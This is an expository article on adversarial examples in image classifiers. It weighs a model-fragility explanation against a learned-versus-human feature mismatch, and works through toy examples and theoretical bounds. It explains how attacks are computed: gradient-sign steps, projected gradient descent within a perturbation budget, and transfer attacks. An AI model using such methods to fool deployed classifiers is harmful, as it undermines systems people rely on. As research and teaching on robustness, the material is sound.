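# Adversarial examples: model fragility or a mismatch between learned and human features

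## Two readings of the same error

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would classify it as before, but a machine-learning model changes its answer. The best-known examples are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand kinds of object, labelled it a gibbon. No pixel value changed by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after producing such inputs for every network and image they tried.

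The two readings give different causes for the same error. On the *fragility reading*, the fitted model has a defect, such as overfitting to its training data or a boundary between two classes that lies too close to the images. On the *mismatch reading*, the model has learned patterns that people do not use but that do predict the label, even on new photographs, and the attacker alters those patterns. The difference matters in practice because fitting the model better might repair a defect but would leave the predictive patterns in the data.

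### How an attack works

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers start with a network whose parameters θ, often millions of numbers, have random values. They adjust θ on a large set of labelled images to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. Then they measure accuracy on test images that were not used in training. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Some uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

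An attacker holds the model's parameters θ fixed and changes the input $x$ to raise the loss. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of this change. Without it, the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. What ε limits depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the L∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value, so with ε = 8/255, each value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Under the L2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

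The budget is an imperfect proxy for "a person would not change their answer". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered images within a norm budget and still changed what people called them. A model agreed with the human labellers on 60 per cent of the images altered by an automated method and on 12 per cent of those altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing. An adversarial example in the strict sense must therefore fit the budget and leave people's answer unchanged.

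Random noise is a poor attack. Szegedy and colleagues distorted handwritten digits with noise until they were hardly readable, and 51 per cent still received the right label, while chosen changes about 6 per cent as large left none correct. What matters is the direction of the change, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image supplies one, because it gives for each pixel value the effect on the loss of raising that value a little. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. The standard attack today is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a repeated update:

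$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows and α is the step size. Each round moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the budget, the projection Π moves the image to the nearest point inside it. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, for instance, Nakkiran (2019) took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label (a *targeted* attack) lowers the loss for that label instead.

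*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack makes this figure misleadingly high. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. They conceded that there might be a few isolated, more damaging points that PGD never reaches.

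The same group gave the main defence its usual form. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images as they are. *Adversarial training* lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that most increases the loss for each image $x$ with label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training then adjusts θ to minimize that loss, which is the outer minimum. In practice, engineers run PGD on each batch of training images and then update θ on the altered images with their original labels.

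An adversarial attack *transfers* when it is computed on one model and also works on another. Transfer lets an attacker target a model without access to its parameters, though the attack is usually weaker. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially in 2017 kept 46 per cent accuracy against an attacker who could compute its gradients and more than 64 per cent against attacks transferred from other networks. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed transfer in 2013 between networks with different numbers of layers and, to their surprise, between networks whose training sets had no images in common.

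### Sensitivity and reliance

Both readings start from the observation that a small change to the image in some direction sharply changes the model's output. They differ on whether that direction has anything to do with the label.

According to the fragility reading, the direction of an adversarial perturbation carries no evidence about new images, and the model responds to it only because of how the fit turned out. Researchers have proposed several defects that could cause this. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to models responding too linearly to their inputs, so that many changes, each too small to matter alone, add up to a large change in the output. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural images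 but fail on other inputs, and they regarded the flaw as something to fix.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the standard version of the mismatch reading in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any signal that improves it, whether that is a tail, a pair of ears or an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. On this reading, the model responds to the sensitive direction because it carries evidence about the label, and an attacker who pushes the image along that direction is forging this evidence.

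In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, the same research group (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) called the contrast *sensitivity versus reliance*. They described a classifier that puts a large weight on a feature that carries no information about natural images. An attacker can flip the classifier's answer by making that feature slightly positive or slightly negative. This classifier is sensitive to a useless feature, but a classifier that relies on a useful one will fail under attack in the same way.

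A toy example with both kinds of feature shows how hard they are to tell apart from the classifier's behavior alone. Suppose a classifier labels photographs as cats ($y = +1$) or dogs ($y = -1$) using only two numbers. The first, $u$, is the average strength of a faint pixel pattern across the left half of the picture, and the second, $v$, is the average strength of another pattern across the right half. Both are measured in brightness steps out of 255. In new photographs, $u$ averages +5 for cats and −5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. $v$ averages 0 for both animals, also with a standard deviation of 1, so it is useless. But the training set was small, $v$ happened to correlate with the labels in it, and training gave $v$ the same weight as $u$. The classifier answers "cat" whenever $u + v$ is above zero, and it is nearly always right on new photographs.

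An attacker with an L∞ budget of 6 steps can shift each of $u$ and $v$ by up to 6. A typical cat has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$, for a score of 5. If the attacker alters only the left half, $u$ falls to −1, the score falls to −1 and the answer becomes "dog". If the attacker alters only the right half, $u$ stays at 5, $v$ falls to −6, and the score is again −1. Both attacks use the same budget and produce the same score and wrong answer, and a person still sees a cat in either picture. Unrestricted PGD would alter both halves at once and lower the score to −7, and we couldn't tell from the result how much of the drop came from changing a useful feature.

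The difference appears when someone tries to repair the classifier by training it on many more photographs. The chance agreement between $v$ and the labels fades, so the refitted classifier drops $v$, which removes some noise and makes it slightly more accurate. But it keeps $u$, because $u$ is the best evidence available, and the attack through the left half works exactly as before.

Engstrom and colleagues pointed to a second way of telling the cases apart, which is to train a new classifier on the attacked pictures, each under the wrong label that the attack aimed at, and test it on ordinary photographs. Pictures attacked through $u$ have $u$ near −1 under the label "dog" and near +1 under "cat". These are the correct signs for those labels, so the new classifier will do well. Pictures attacked through $v$ train it to rely on $v$, which doesn't help on new photographs. They would also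 train it to associate $u$ with the wrong labels, since the attack left cats with $u = 5$ under the label "dog".

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues formalized these intuitions for the two-class case, with labels +1 and −1. They defined a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. This definition is broad enough to cover $u$, $v$ and how furry an image is.

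A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[y\, f(x)\Big] \geq \rho$$

The product of the feature's value and the correct label, averaged over the data, is at least ρ. The feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so it is evidence about the label on unaltered data.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if

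$$\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that the budget allows on image $x$. In words: let an adversary make the worst allowed change to every image, worst for this particular feature, and then take the same average. If it still comes out at γ or more, the feature remains evidence about the label under attack.

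A *useful non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but under attack its average agreement with the label drops below zero, so on average it pushes a classifier that relies on it toward the wrong label.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that for a linear feature, the average under attack equals the ordinary usefulness minus ε times a fixed ratio that depends on the feature's weights and the spread of the data. In the toy example, $u$ has a standard deviation of about 5.1 over cats and dogs together, so its usefulness after scaling is 5/5.1, or 0.98. A budget of 6 subtracts 6/5.1, or 1.18, and leaves −0.20, so $u$ is useful but non-robust. The usefulness of $v$ is 0, so it meets neither definition. A third feature, the darkness of the ears, might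 average +40 for cats and −40 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 3 within each class. Its usefulness would fall by only 0.15, from near 1.00 to about 0.85, so it would be robustly useful.

Whether a feature is robust in this sense depends on the budget. With a budget of 4 steps instead of 6, $u$ keeps a positive average of 0.20 and is therefore robust. Human judgment enters the definitions only through the choice of $\Delta$, which is a decision about which changes should not matter. Ilyas and colleagues therefore called adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because those changes can still alter features that predict the label in the data.

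A classifier in this framework adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$ and reports the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x) + b\Big)$$

In a deep network, the features are the activations of the second-to-last layer, which feed a final linear classifier. The simplest training loss is the negative of the average of $y$ times the sum inside the brackets. It falls as the weighted features agree better with the label, whether or not those features are robust. The adversarial loss does distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because its inner maximum makes every non-robust feature harmful to a classifier that uses it.

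The definitions have remained useful, although Goh and Nakkiran both objected that they are too broad. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) still use them in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, in a multiclass version in which a feature returns one number per class. They also stress that features must be properties of the data, correlated with the label in the distribution itself and not just in one model's weights, which the original wording leaves implicit.

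### What each reading predicts

The two readings predict different results for some experiments, though fewer than one might hope. The table lists five kinds of test. In the table, "regularisation" means any penalty or restriction during training that discourages needlessly complicated fits.

| Test | Fragility reading | Mismatch reading | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from perturbed images alone (train on attacked images under the attack's target labels, test on ordinary images) | Accuracy at chance or below | Accuracy well above chance | Small |
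| Transfer to other models | Weak if the defect comes from one random start or one sample; strong if training gives every model the same defect | Strong among models that learn the same features; weaker where they learn different ones | Large |
| Defences that only improve the fit (more data, regularisation, a smoother boundary) | Robust accuracy rises; ordinary accuracy holds or rises | Little gain while useful non-robust features stay in the data | Partial: a method may also happen to weaken such features |
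| Cost of robustness in accuracy | None in principle; some if the network is too small or the data too few | A cost where non-robust features carry information that robust ones lack | Large: either reading can accommodate a cost or its absence |
| Response of people | Answers unchanged; no lean toward the model's wrong label, even in forced guesses | Answers unchanged; a slight lean is possible if people register part of the pattern | Large: the readings differ only over the lean |

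Both the mismatch and fragility readings can explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues argued that any two models trained on the same kind of data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a change that imitates those features will cause errors in both. Five years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer without relying on useful hidden patterns. They argued that models with different architectures end up with similar weights when they learn the same task, so they share the same excessive linearity and are vulnerable to changes in the same directions.

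In the toy example, two classifiers fitted to the same small set of photographs will both put weight on $v$, so an attack through $v$ will transfer between them even though $v$ is useless. If their training sets are independent, they are unlikely to both pick up $v$ by chance. The early finding that attacks transfer across disjoint training sets is therefore evidence against accidents of sampling, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded from it that overfitting to a particular model or training set could not fully explain adversarial examples. Transfer would still be expected, however, if the training method built the same defect into every network.

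Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but this drop is also hard to interpret. *Ignition Phase* (2025) links it to a fundamental trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The mismatch reading explains the drop, because a model that gives up useful features has less evidence to classify with. However, Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, so a network of fixed size might lose accuracy because it is too small for the harder task. The mismatch reading also doesn't require accuracy to fall. Ilyas and colleagues described data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet standard training finds an accurate, non-robust classifier and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

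Adversarial training changes the model's training objective, rather than only improving the fit. It should help whether the errors come from a bad boundary or from useful non-robust features, so its successes are little help in deciding between the two readings. Results from a defence that kept the same objective and fit the same data better would be more informative.

Under both readings, people's answers should stay the same, because an input counts as an adversarial example only if it leaves them unchanged. Under the mismatch reading, people do not use the patterns in question, but their visual system may still register a trace of them. Such a trace might show up when an experimenter forces a quick choice between the true label and the model's wrong one. If the perturbation has no connection with the wrong class, there is no such trace to register.

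### Both can hold at once

In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Ilyas and colleagues did not mean that adversarial examples are features and therefore cannot be bugs, although the title suggests it and Nakkiran reported that many readers had drawn that conclusion. They noted in a footnote that vulnerability may also have other causes. In their reply to critics, Engstrom and colleagues listed two "non-claims". They did not claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and they pointed to theoretical work in which overfitting or high dimension is enough to produce them. They also did not claim that the dataset alone is responsible, since useful non-robust features might be present in the data but learned only by certain architectures.

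Their actual claim is narrower and harder to dispute. If some adversarial examples come from useful features, fixing every bug in the model will not remove them. In the toy classifier, removing $v$ improves the model, but the attack through $u$ still works.

Nakkiran went further, using adversarial examples he had built to be pure bugs to argue that real networks have both problems at once. Crawford and colleagues likewise separate "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights, from examples that manipulate features of the data. They suspect that the two lie on a spectrum and that many perturbations do some of each. If so, the question is how much of a given model's vulnerability each reading explains for a particular attack and perturbation budget. Opinion has moved toward the mismatch reading. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly explain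 adversarial examples by features of the data.

Some accounts don't fit neatly under either reading. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap and interfere. An attacker changes many unrelated features slightly, and the interference adds up on the one feature that decides the label. This looks like a defect in how the network stores features, which would place it under the fragility reading. Yet the interfering features are useful, and Gorton and Lewis argue that this is why a new model can learn to classify ordinary images from perturbed and mislabelled ones. If they are right, even learning from perturbed images separates the two readings less clearly than the table suggests.

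## Mathematical models of vulnerability

Theorists on both sides have built small problems in which they can calculate when a slight change to an input flips a classifier's answer. All of these problems are far simpler than classifying photographs, and each theorem depends on an assumption about the classifier or the data. That assumption usually determines whether theorists attribute the vulnerability to the fitted model, to the data, or to a difference between which changes are small for a model and which are small for a person.

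### Pockets and straight lines

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the low-probability pockets they described are dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. This would explain how the pockets could be too rare to appear in a test set yet lie close to practically every image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier should make no errors on a random test set. Yet every test number has misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

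So a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still have errors everywhere. But the example doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues suspected the strong non-linearity of deep networks, which would mean the cause lies in the model.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the opposite property. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each of $d$ input values by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. The sign of the score decides the label. If an attacker changes each input value by some $\delta_i$ no larger than ε, the score moves by

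$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\delta_i \;\leq\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Each term $w_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as $w_i$. The attacker therefore changes the score most by shifting every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, or in the opposite direction to lower the score. The score then changes by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights (their L1 norm). No input value moves by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs.

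A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. The L1 norm of the weights is then 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 the attacker moves the score by about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel. The score then shifts by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as typical random noise of the same size per pixel.

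This also explains why training on noise protects a network much less than training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network on digits with random changes and another on attacked digits. The noise-trained network still misclassified at least 86 per cent of digits attacked with a single gradient-sign step, hardly better than the 89 per cent for an ordinary network. The network trained on attacked digits misclassified 18 per cent. Plain linear classifiers fail in the same way. One that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error misclassified 99 per cent of digits attacked with ε = 0.25.

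The linear account assumes that a deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier between an image and its altered copy. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this likely because engineers choose nearly linear components to make networks easier to train. If so, the vulnerability would come from the model, and a sufficiently non-linear model could avoid it.

Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing because the ordinary score grows with the number of inputs just as the attack's effect does, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. The Euclidean length of the change that fooled them on 99 per cent of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel was nearly the same, and the change was no harder to see. They also built two classes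 of image on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of each image is random noise, and the other half is all black or all white. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can change its output only by turning the black half white, which also changes a person's answer.

Later measurements went against the assumption of local linearity. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines leading away from real images, and found that lines in the gradient-sign direction cross significantly more of them than lines in a random direction. The slope can stay roughly constant across many small bends, so this is stronger evidence against exact linearity than against approximate linearity. But Ilyas and colleagues added that some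 adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

Part of the linear account still holds. Suppose that each of $d$ input values is shifted toward the correct label by $\eta$ on average, and that all weights have size $m$. The ordinary score is about $\eta m d$, and an attack that changes each input by $\varepsilon$ can reduce it by $\varepsilon m d$. The attack therefore succeeds whenever $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\eta$, regardless of the number of inputs. The number of inputs matters indirectly, because a classifier with more of them can average out more noise and still be accurate when $\eta$ is tiny. Linearity is then less important than how thinly the evidence is spread across the inputs, which is the starting point of the main theory of a mismatch between learned and human features.

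### Boundaries that lean

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. These images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In directions where they don't vary, training provides no information about how to place the boundary between two classes.

In the simplest case, the images lie on a flat sheet, and the classifier's boundary crosses it at a right angle. If the boundary is tilted by an angle θ toward a direction in which the images do not vary, every image keeps its label and accuracy stays the same, but each image's distance to the boundary is multiplied by cos θ. A tilt of 84 degrees leaves about a tenth of the original distance. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short step off the sheet, while random noise will rarely point in the right direction.

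Real data vary a little in almost every direction, so tilting the boundary relabels some images, but the number can be very small. For normally distributed data whose variance is a million times smaller in the tilting direction, Tanay and Griffin calculated that increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees would relabel only 0.2 per cent of images.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) measured the strength of adversarial examples by how far a classifier's boundary tilts away from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each image the label of the class whose average image is closer. Some tilt usually lowers the error rate, but tilting the boundary beyond the point of lowest error only makes adversarial examples stronger. They attributed this excess tilt to overfitting, and stronger regularisation removed it in their experiments with linear classifiers.

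The theory assumes that the data have directions of very low variance and that training leaves the boundary free to lean along them. It attributes the excess lean to the model, so a better fit should reduce it. Some lean lowers the error rate, however, and removing it reduces accuracy. This useful lean is close to what Ilyas and colleagues later called reliance on a useful non-robust feature. They rejected overfitting as the general explanation because, in their training experiments, perturbations carried information about the target class that generalized to new images.

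### Geometry in many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether high dimension and a few ordinary errors could be enough to produce adversarial examples. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on, using spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used PGD to search for errors, keeping every altered point on its own sphere so that the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

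They proved that this had to happen to any classifier with some remaining error. If a model has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to any equator you draw. The best a model can do is to gather its errors into a single cap around one pole, and even a cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, where most points are. In 500 dimensions, 99 per cent accuracy gives a distance of about 0.10. To double this, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit.

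One of these designs also shows how a model can be so accurate and still have errors throughout the input space. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per axis, and it is perfect only if all 500 lie within a certain range. After training on a million points, the model had 325 coefficients outside that range. On a typical point, the effects of the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out, so the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point toward the axes whose coefficients are wrong. Training the same network on an unlimited supply of points brought all 500 coefficients within the range and left no adversarial examples.

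On the spheres, adversarial examples arise because the geometry places the few remaining ordinary errors close to every point, and more data can remove those errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another solution, which links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, so they form one cluster, while points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and stay isolated. Moving a point slightly doesn't change its group, so the classifier is robust.

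Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for limits that apply to every classifier, however accurate. They treated images as points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random member of this class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 budget of ε, with probability at least

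$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here $U_c$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class evenly fills half the cube, $U_c$ is 2, and a budget of 1 is enough for 99.94 per cent of its members. With 3,072 inputs the cube's diagonal is 55, so a change of 1 is small.

But classes of photographs are far more concentrated than that. Suppose a class fills only half the range of each of the 3,072 values. Then $U_c$ is $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε passes about 18, far above the L2 budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The bound is even weaker for L∞ attacks. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the primary cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than the dimension.

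Such a theorem applies to people as well as models, because it covers every way of dividing the cube into classes. If it held for small changes to photographs, people too would often see a different object after such a change, and the altered picture would then not be an adversarial example. The theorem therefore can't explain why models and people classify the same altered picture differently.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates theories like Gilmer's, in which adversarial examples follow from ordinary test error, from a smaller group of bounds that hold for any classifier. The second group measures how well the classes can be told apart when an attacker may move every point within a perturbation budget, so vulnerability depends on the data and the budget together. As evidence against such barriers, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that researchers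 have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the family of geometric theorems used by Gilmer and Shafahi to networks with random weights. Because these networks are untrained, their vulnerability cannot come from predictive patterns in a training set. This gives some support to the fragility reading, though trained networks may fail for additional reasons.

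### Too few examples or too few parameters

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) describes a problem in which one training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy takes many more. Each input is $y\theta^*$ plus random noise, where $y$ is the label and $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector with $d$ entries and length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

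With a single example, the weights are $\theta^*$ plus a lot of noise. On a new input, the noise largely cancels across the $d$ entries, and the classifier is usually right. Under an L∞ attack, it doesn't cancel, because the attacker subtracts ε times the L1 norm of the weights, as in the linear account, and noise in any weight makes this norm larger. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so it falls to the size of the signal once $n$ is around $\sigma^2$, which is of order $\sqrt{d}$. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give this figure as the number of examples that the averaging classifier needs. For an input with 3,072 entries, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but the theorem leaves the constant open, so it gives only the rate at which the requirement grows with $d$.

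On this theory, the classifier is fragile because it has seen too few examples, and more examples would fix this without changing the training objective. Ilyas and colleagues saw no conflict with their own view, because robust training discards non-robust features. Each example then carries less usable information, so training should require more examples.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about the number of parameters. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with noisy labels more closely than the noise allows, so that it has partly memorised them. Then its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

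$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit all $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, but its Lipschitz constant will be of order $\sqrt{d}$ or more. To keep the constant from growing with the dimension, the model needs about $nd$ parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, $nd$ is about 47 million. Label noise matters because a model that memorises wrong labels has to change its answer sharply between neighbouring inputs. Nakkiran also used label noise to produce a fragile network on a task without useful non-robust features.

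The cause of vulnerability here is a model that is too small for its data. A large model makes a smooth fit possible, but the law doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The result also assumes isoperimetry, roughly that the data are spread out so that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Without this assumption, on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). Other theorists have since extended the law to losses commonly used for classification. A smooth fit to the training set is also not the same as robust accuracy on new images, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) tries to connect the two.

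### One strong clue and many weak ones

Except for the bounds that hold for every classifier, all the theories so far leave open the possibility that a better fit, more data or a different model could remove the vulnerability. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which the most accurate classifier is vulnerable even with unlimited data.

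Each input in the problem has one robust feature and many weak ones. Suppose the robust feature equals the label, +1 or −1, 95 per cent of the time and the opposite of the label otherwise. Suppose also that there are 900 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54 per cent of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9 per cent of the time.

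An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 away from the label, which moves the mean from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label. The classifier that averages the weak features is then right only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The robust feature remains predictive, because turning +1 into −1 would take a change of 2.

A classifier that combines both kinds of feature can't escape either. Call the two labels cat and dog. After the attack, 95 per cent of cats have a robust feature that points to "cat" and weak features that look exactly like a dog's. The same combination occurs naturally in the 5 per cent of dogs whose robust feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to call these inputs dogs. But the attacked cats produce the combination 19 times as often as ordinary dogs do, so every bit of accuracy on those dogs costs 19 times as much under attack. In general, Tsipras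 and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the robust feature. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate keeps at most 19 per cent under attack, and one that is 96 per cent accurate keeps at most 76 per cent. They also showed that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds the other solution, which relies on the robust feature and is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

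Attacks also transfer between classifiers in this problem, because any classifier trained on independent samples will rely on the same weak features. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas robust training ignored pixels below a correlation threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier, and adding each further group of pixels increased accuracy but reduced robustness.

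*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples, because the altered input may belong to the other class. For a typical attacked cat, the weak features favour "dog" by a factor of about 66 million, while the robust feature favours "cat" by a factor of 19. Anyone who knew the distribution would therefore put the odds of "dog" at more than three million to one. The input still counts as a cat only because of the chosen budget. The objection thus largely restates the mismatch reading, in which the classifier reads the evidence correctly and is wrong only by comparison with a judge who uses the robust feature alone.

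Real photographs may not fit this model. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found the classes well separated relative to the usual perturbation budgets. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets, and any accuracy lost in making it robust would come from current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, trained models might get their accuracy from non-robust features and would lose some of it when robust training removes those features.

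Some theorists attribute vulnerability to the computing time or complexity that a robust classifier requires. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the proofs behind these theories rely on data in which a faint signal encodes the correct label. This signal is a useful non-robust feature because an ordinary classifier can read it and an attacker can erase it.

### Two measures of a small change

Ilyas and colleagues then gave a version in which the mismatch can be calculated. The two classes are normal distributions centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the data spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed data most probable, and classifies a new input x by the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the directions of spread line up with the axes, each direction gets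 a weight equal to its entry in μ divided by its variance. A direction with little spread gets a large weight, because even a small shift along it is strong evidence of the class.

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations of the data, while the attacker's L2 norm treats all directions equally. In directions where the data vary little, the attacker can therefore take a step that is short by the L2 norm but long by the Mahalanobis distance.

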